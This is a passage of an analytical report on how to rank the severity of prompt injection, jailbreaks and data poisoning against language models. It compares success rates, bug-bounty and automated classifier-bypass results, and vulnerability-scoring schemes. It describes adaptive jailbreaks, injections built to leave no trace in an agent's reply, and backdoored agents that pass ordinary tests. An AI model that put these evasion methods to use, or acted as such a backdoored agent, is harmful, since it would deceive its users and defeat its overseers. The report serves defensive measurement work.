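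In the attack tree about stolen customer records, injection ranked first only if the assistant obeyed injected text more than 2.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the competition was 8.5%, which gives injection a 0.8 × 0.085 × 0.5 = 0.034 chance of success and ranks it first. Opus 4.5's rate was 0.5%, which lowers the chance to 0.002 and ranks injection last. Two companies could therefore need to rank injection differently only because they bought different models.

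*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Participants used both direct attacks and indirect injections, which allows a more direct comparison between the two.

| What the attacker wanted | Direct attacks | Indirect injections |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
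| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect injection had the higher success rate for every goal that competitors pursued both directly and indirectly. The second row is the closest comparison with jailbreaks, since a user who directly asks for prohibited content is attempting a jailbreak. The results are good evidence that indirect injection was easier against the models of mid-2025. They don't show that it did more damage, and those models are now old. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had the best score yet recorded on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company behind the 2026 competition.

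### Jailbreaks of recent models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a June 2026 test of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers used four families of automated attack to try to get answers to 7,826 harmful requests, and had every apparent success judged again. According to AI4I (2026), the Italian institute whose laboratory developed the testing software, fixed tricks such as writing the request in code or presenting it as role-play worked at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts on each model.

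Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from adaptive attacks, in which a second model rewrites the request after each refusal. These usually succeeded within one or two rewrites, so further attempts helped the attacker little. A test that used only fixed attacks would have made both models look almost immune to jailbreaks.

Finding a new jailbreak has also become faster. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic ran bug bounties on the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. It then tested an automated attack system on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. Anthropic says the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of question and classifier. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. An outsider without Anthropic's computing power and knowledge of the classifiers might need longer.

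The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale gives a lower score to a jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries. If an attacker can automate both, the same jailbreak should score higher, even though neither the technique nor the model has changed.

New models don't always refuse harmful requests more reliably than older ones. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic has since released version 5.2, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the June results for Fable 5 are two versions out of date.

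### Why the results don't share a scale

The main results for the three classes are in different units.

| Attack class | Result | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (gibberish) | 250 | Documents that were enough for the backdoor to work |
| Data poisoning (harmful action) | 92.7% | Triggered prompts with at least one success in 32 tries |
| Indirect prompt injection | 0.5% to 8.5% | Successful attempts as a share of all attempts |
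| Jailbreak, fixed tricks | 0.2% or less | Successful attempts as a share of all attempts |
| Jailbreak, automated search | 24 to 48 hours | Time to match or beat the best human submission |

The first row gives the cost of a successful attack, while the third gives the success rate of a single attempt. Neither experiment provides a way to convert between the two. Even the two rows with the same unit aren't comparable, because people wrote the injections and software generated the jailbreaks.

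Success rates can differ just as much within one class. Researchers have published at least five figures for how vulnerable Claude Opus 4.5 is to prompt injection. Three come from Dziemian and colleagues and two from a Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Measure | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Competition attempts that succeeded | 0.5% |
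| Attacks that had already worked on some model and also worked on this one | 2.5% |
| Benchmark attacks that succeeded on one try | 4.7% |
| Competition scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35% |
| Benchmark attacks that succeeded within 100 tries | 63% |

All five can be correct. But comparing the 63% with a jailbreak rate of 0.2% makes injection look hundreds of times easier, when most of that gap comes from a difference in the number of tries.

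A fair comparison would give attackers the same budget for each class of attack and measure what they could achieve. FAR.AI's dollar estimates already provide part of this comparison for jailbreaks. Similar estimates for injection and poisoning would put the ease of all three classes on one scale.

### The effect of repeated attempts

If attempts are independent, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100 = 0.634). A defender who looks only at the 1% rate can therefore underestimate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

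Repeated attempts succeed less often than they would if each try were independent. In the Gray Swan results for Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 4.7% for one try, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Independent tries would have given 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The measured figures almost exactly fit a simple model in which each try has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the test cases and no chance on the rest. That would produce 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other patterns could also fit three numbers, but if this one is roughly right, a thousand tries would succeed hardly more often than a hundred.

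The success rate also flattened over repeated attempts for the next model, Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for an agent operating a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, at least one success in 200 would have been practically certain. Safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, so the agent's environment mattered more than the number of attempts.

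A result for many tries is also a poor guide to a single try. Hu and colleagues' figure of 92.7% within 32 tries could equally come from an agent that obeys the trigger about 8% of the time on every prompt, or from one that always obeys on 92.7% of prompts and never on the rest. In a single test, the second agent would usually obey the trigger and the first usually would not.

Some attack classes allow more tries than others, and poisoning probably allows the fewest. A poisoner may wait months for a developer to train and release a model before finding out whether the attack worked, but a single success reaches everyone who uses that model. Ranking classes by success rate per attempt would therefore understate the severity of poisoning.

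### What incident records miss

Incident records can show which attacks do harm outside experiments, but counting incidents is an imperfect way to rank severity. In the incident counts behind OWASP's 2026 list, misinformation was near the top and prompt injection was outside the top ten. Misinformation can occur without an attacker, so that ranking partly reflects how often models make mistakes. It also gives every record the same weight, regardless of how much harm the incident did.

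CVE records cover only flaws in particular products. They work well for an injection like EchoLeak, which Microsoft could fix in Copilot, but poorly for jailbreaks. One jailbreak technique may work on models from several companies, and a developer may respond by adjusting a classifier without declaring a flaw. Jailbreaks therefore rarely get a CVE number, and a count of CVEs by class would make them look rare even if people used them often.

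Evidence about jailbreaks is mostly in developers' private logs, and users who succeed have good reason to keep quiet. After a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic checked the hacker's examples. It concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the others contained only general, publicly available information, according to SecurityWeek. A wider review of recent use found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content. Only Anthropic could have done that review, and it had a strong interest in the result.

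Poisoning is probably the hardest class to detect. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on general ability tests after pretraining, and the finished agents never ran the attacker's command on a standard set of ordinary tasks. A company that tested such an agent in the usual way would have no reason to suspect it. If the agent later did something harmful, investigators might blame an injection or an ordinary error, because the poisoned web pages could have disappeared years earlier.

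Injections can also stay hidden from users. To count as successful, an attack in the 2026 competition usually had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply, which may be all a busy user reads. Logs of the agent's actions could reveal the attack, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose a database contains 120 injections and 3 poisonings. If victims detect and report 30% of injections but only 0.5% of poisonings, there were actually 400 injections and 600 poisonings. These percentages are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, so even a fortyfold difference in recorded incidents is weak evidence about which attack is more common.

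Records also depend on what researchers look for. A competition that pays for injections will produce thousands of them. Microsoft's severity classification has an entry for injection and none for data poisoning, so people who report flaws to Microsoft have a reason to look for injections. The resulting reports can seem to confirm that injection deserves the most attention.

### Testing severity scores against exploitation

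Software security had a similar problem with CVSS. Organisations fixed the highest-scoring flaws first, and for years few people checked whether attackers used those flaws more than others. In *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, Allodi and Massacci (2014) applied a method that medical researchers had used in the 1950s to link smoking with lung cancer by comparing how many lung cancer patients and similar patients without the disease smoked. Allodi and Massacci took flaws that attackers had exploited and similar flaws that they hadn't, and compared how many in each group had a high CVSS score.

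They found that fixing a flaw only because it had a high score was no better than choosing flaws at random. Suppose, for example, that attackers exploit 50 of 1,000 flaws, and 400 of the 1,000 have a high score. If 20 of the exploited flaws are among those 400, a team that fixes all 400 prevents 40% of the exploitation by doing 40% of the work. Fixing 400 flaws chosen at random would prevent the same share on average. A useful score might have put 40 of the 50 exploited flaws among the 400.

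FIRST usually defends CVSS by saying that it doesn't measure risk. That defence has some merit here, since a flaw can be severe even if nobody has exploited it yet. But half of the CVSS formula measures how easy an attack is, and attackers should prefer easy, damaging attacks. If their choices have no relation to the score, either the score misjudges ease and damage, or attackers care more about something else, such as how many companies use the software. The study doesn't establish which. It also predates CVSS version 3, so the current formulas could do better.

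The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) forecasts how likely a vulnerability is to be exploited in the next 30 days, which CVSS leaves out. It uses more than 1,400 features and data from organisations that monitor attacks on the internet. Resilient Cyber reports that teams using version 3 could cover the same risk as with CVSS with about an eighth of the work.

An EPSS prediction can turn out wrong, so it is easier to test than a severity score. If EPSS gives 1,000 flaws a 5% chance each, attackers should exploit about 50 of them within the month. If the number is lower or higher, the model needs correcting. But EPSS doesn't estimate damage or account for a particular company's systems. It also scores only flaws that have a CVE number, so it can score EchoLeak but not a jailbreak without one.

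### The US government's new deadlines

In June 2026, CISA issued *BOD 26-04*, a directive that replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies. Since 2021, CISA has kept a catalogue of flaws known to be exploited, which agencies already had to fix quickly. The directive combines that catalogue with three other criteria: whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control.

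The questions form an SSVC decision table with 16 combinations of answers. *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon group that helped create SSVC, gives the deadline for each combination.

| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Impact | Not in the catalogue | In the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial or total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
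| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

Known exploitation shortens every deadline except the three-day one, for which it adds a check for signs of a break-in. CISA (2026) says one reason to act faster is that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks.

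The table is simpler than CVSS, but raters can still disagree about how to rate attacks on language models. Suppose an agency runs an email assistant with a flaw like EchoLeak, which attackers can automate but are not known to have exploited. Strangers can't log in to the assistant but can send it text, so a rater could call it exposed or not exposed. If the flaw leaks any document the assistant can read, a rater could also call the impact partial or total. The deadline is 60, 14 or 3 days, depending on these two answers.

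SSVC's definition of impact counts an attack as partial if it gives the attacker only a very low chance of total control. CERT/CC's guide sets no threshold for "very low", so a rater has to decide whether the 0.5% attack success rate against Opus 4.5 qualifies, and whether to use the chance of success in one attempt or in a hundred.

It is too early to know whether the new rules prevent more break-ins, because agencies have until December 7, 2026 to meet the deadlines. The rules also depend on someone answering four questions about each flaw. CISA says it publishes answers to three of them for every CVE, but VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, says only 45.8% of CVEs have SSVC data. Agencies would have to work out the missing answers themselves.

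### What a similar test would need for language models

A case-control study is probably the most practical way to test severity ratings for attacks on language models, because it doesn't require counting every attack. Researchers would collect confirmed incidents, match each with a similar attack that did no known harm, and compare the severity ratings of the two groups. If the true rate of high ratings is 60% among the harmful cases and 40% among the others, a study with about 100 attacks in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

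To test whether a severity score predicts which flaws attackers will use, researchers would have to collect the ratings before the incidents happen. A rater who knows that an attack cost a company millions will probably score it higher, and the test would then measure hindsight. The score also can't take existing exploitation into account. AIVSS raises its score when attackers are already using a flaw, so researchers would have to remove that multiplier before the test.

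Researchers would need a shared identifier for each technique, like the CVE numbers used for software flaws. Without one, they couldn't tell whether five reports describe five jailbreaks or the same jailbreak on five models. Each record would also need the date, the model version, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts and the harm that followed. Most of that information is in the logs of developers and their customers, who may not want to share it because the logs contain private conversations.

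Detection rates are harder to obtain, but companies could measure some of them. A company might mix 200 harmless test injections into the emails its assistant reads. If its monitoring catches 60, it detects about 30% of that kind of injection. If the company has recorded 120 such attacks, about 400 probably occurred. For poisoning, researchers could plant backdoors in test models and ask auditors who don't know the triggers to find them. Real attackers may be better at hiding than the people who write the tests, so both methods would tend to overestimate detection.

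Poisoning would also need a longer observation period. EPSS estimates the chance of exploitation over the next 30 days, which suits software flaws that attackers can use as soon as they learn of them. A poisoned page may enter a dataset one year and a model the next, and do damage only when someone uses the trigger. A month-long study of all attacks would record injections and jailbreaks but miss nearly all poisoning, however severe.
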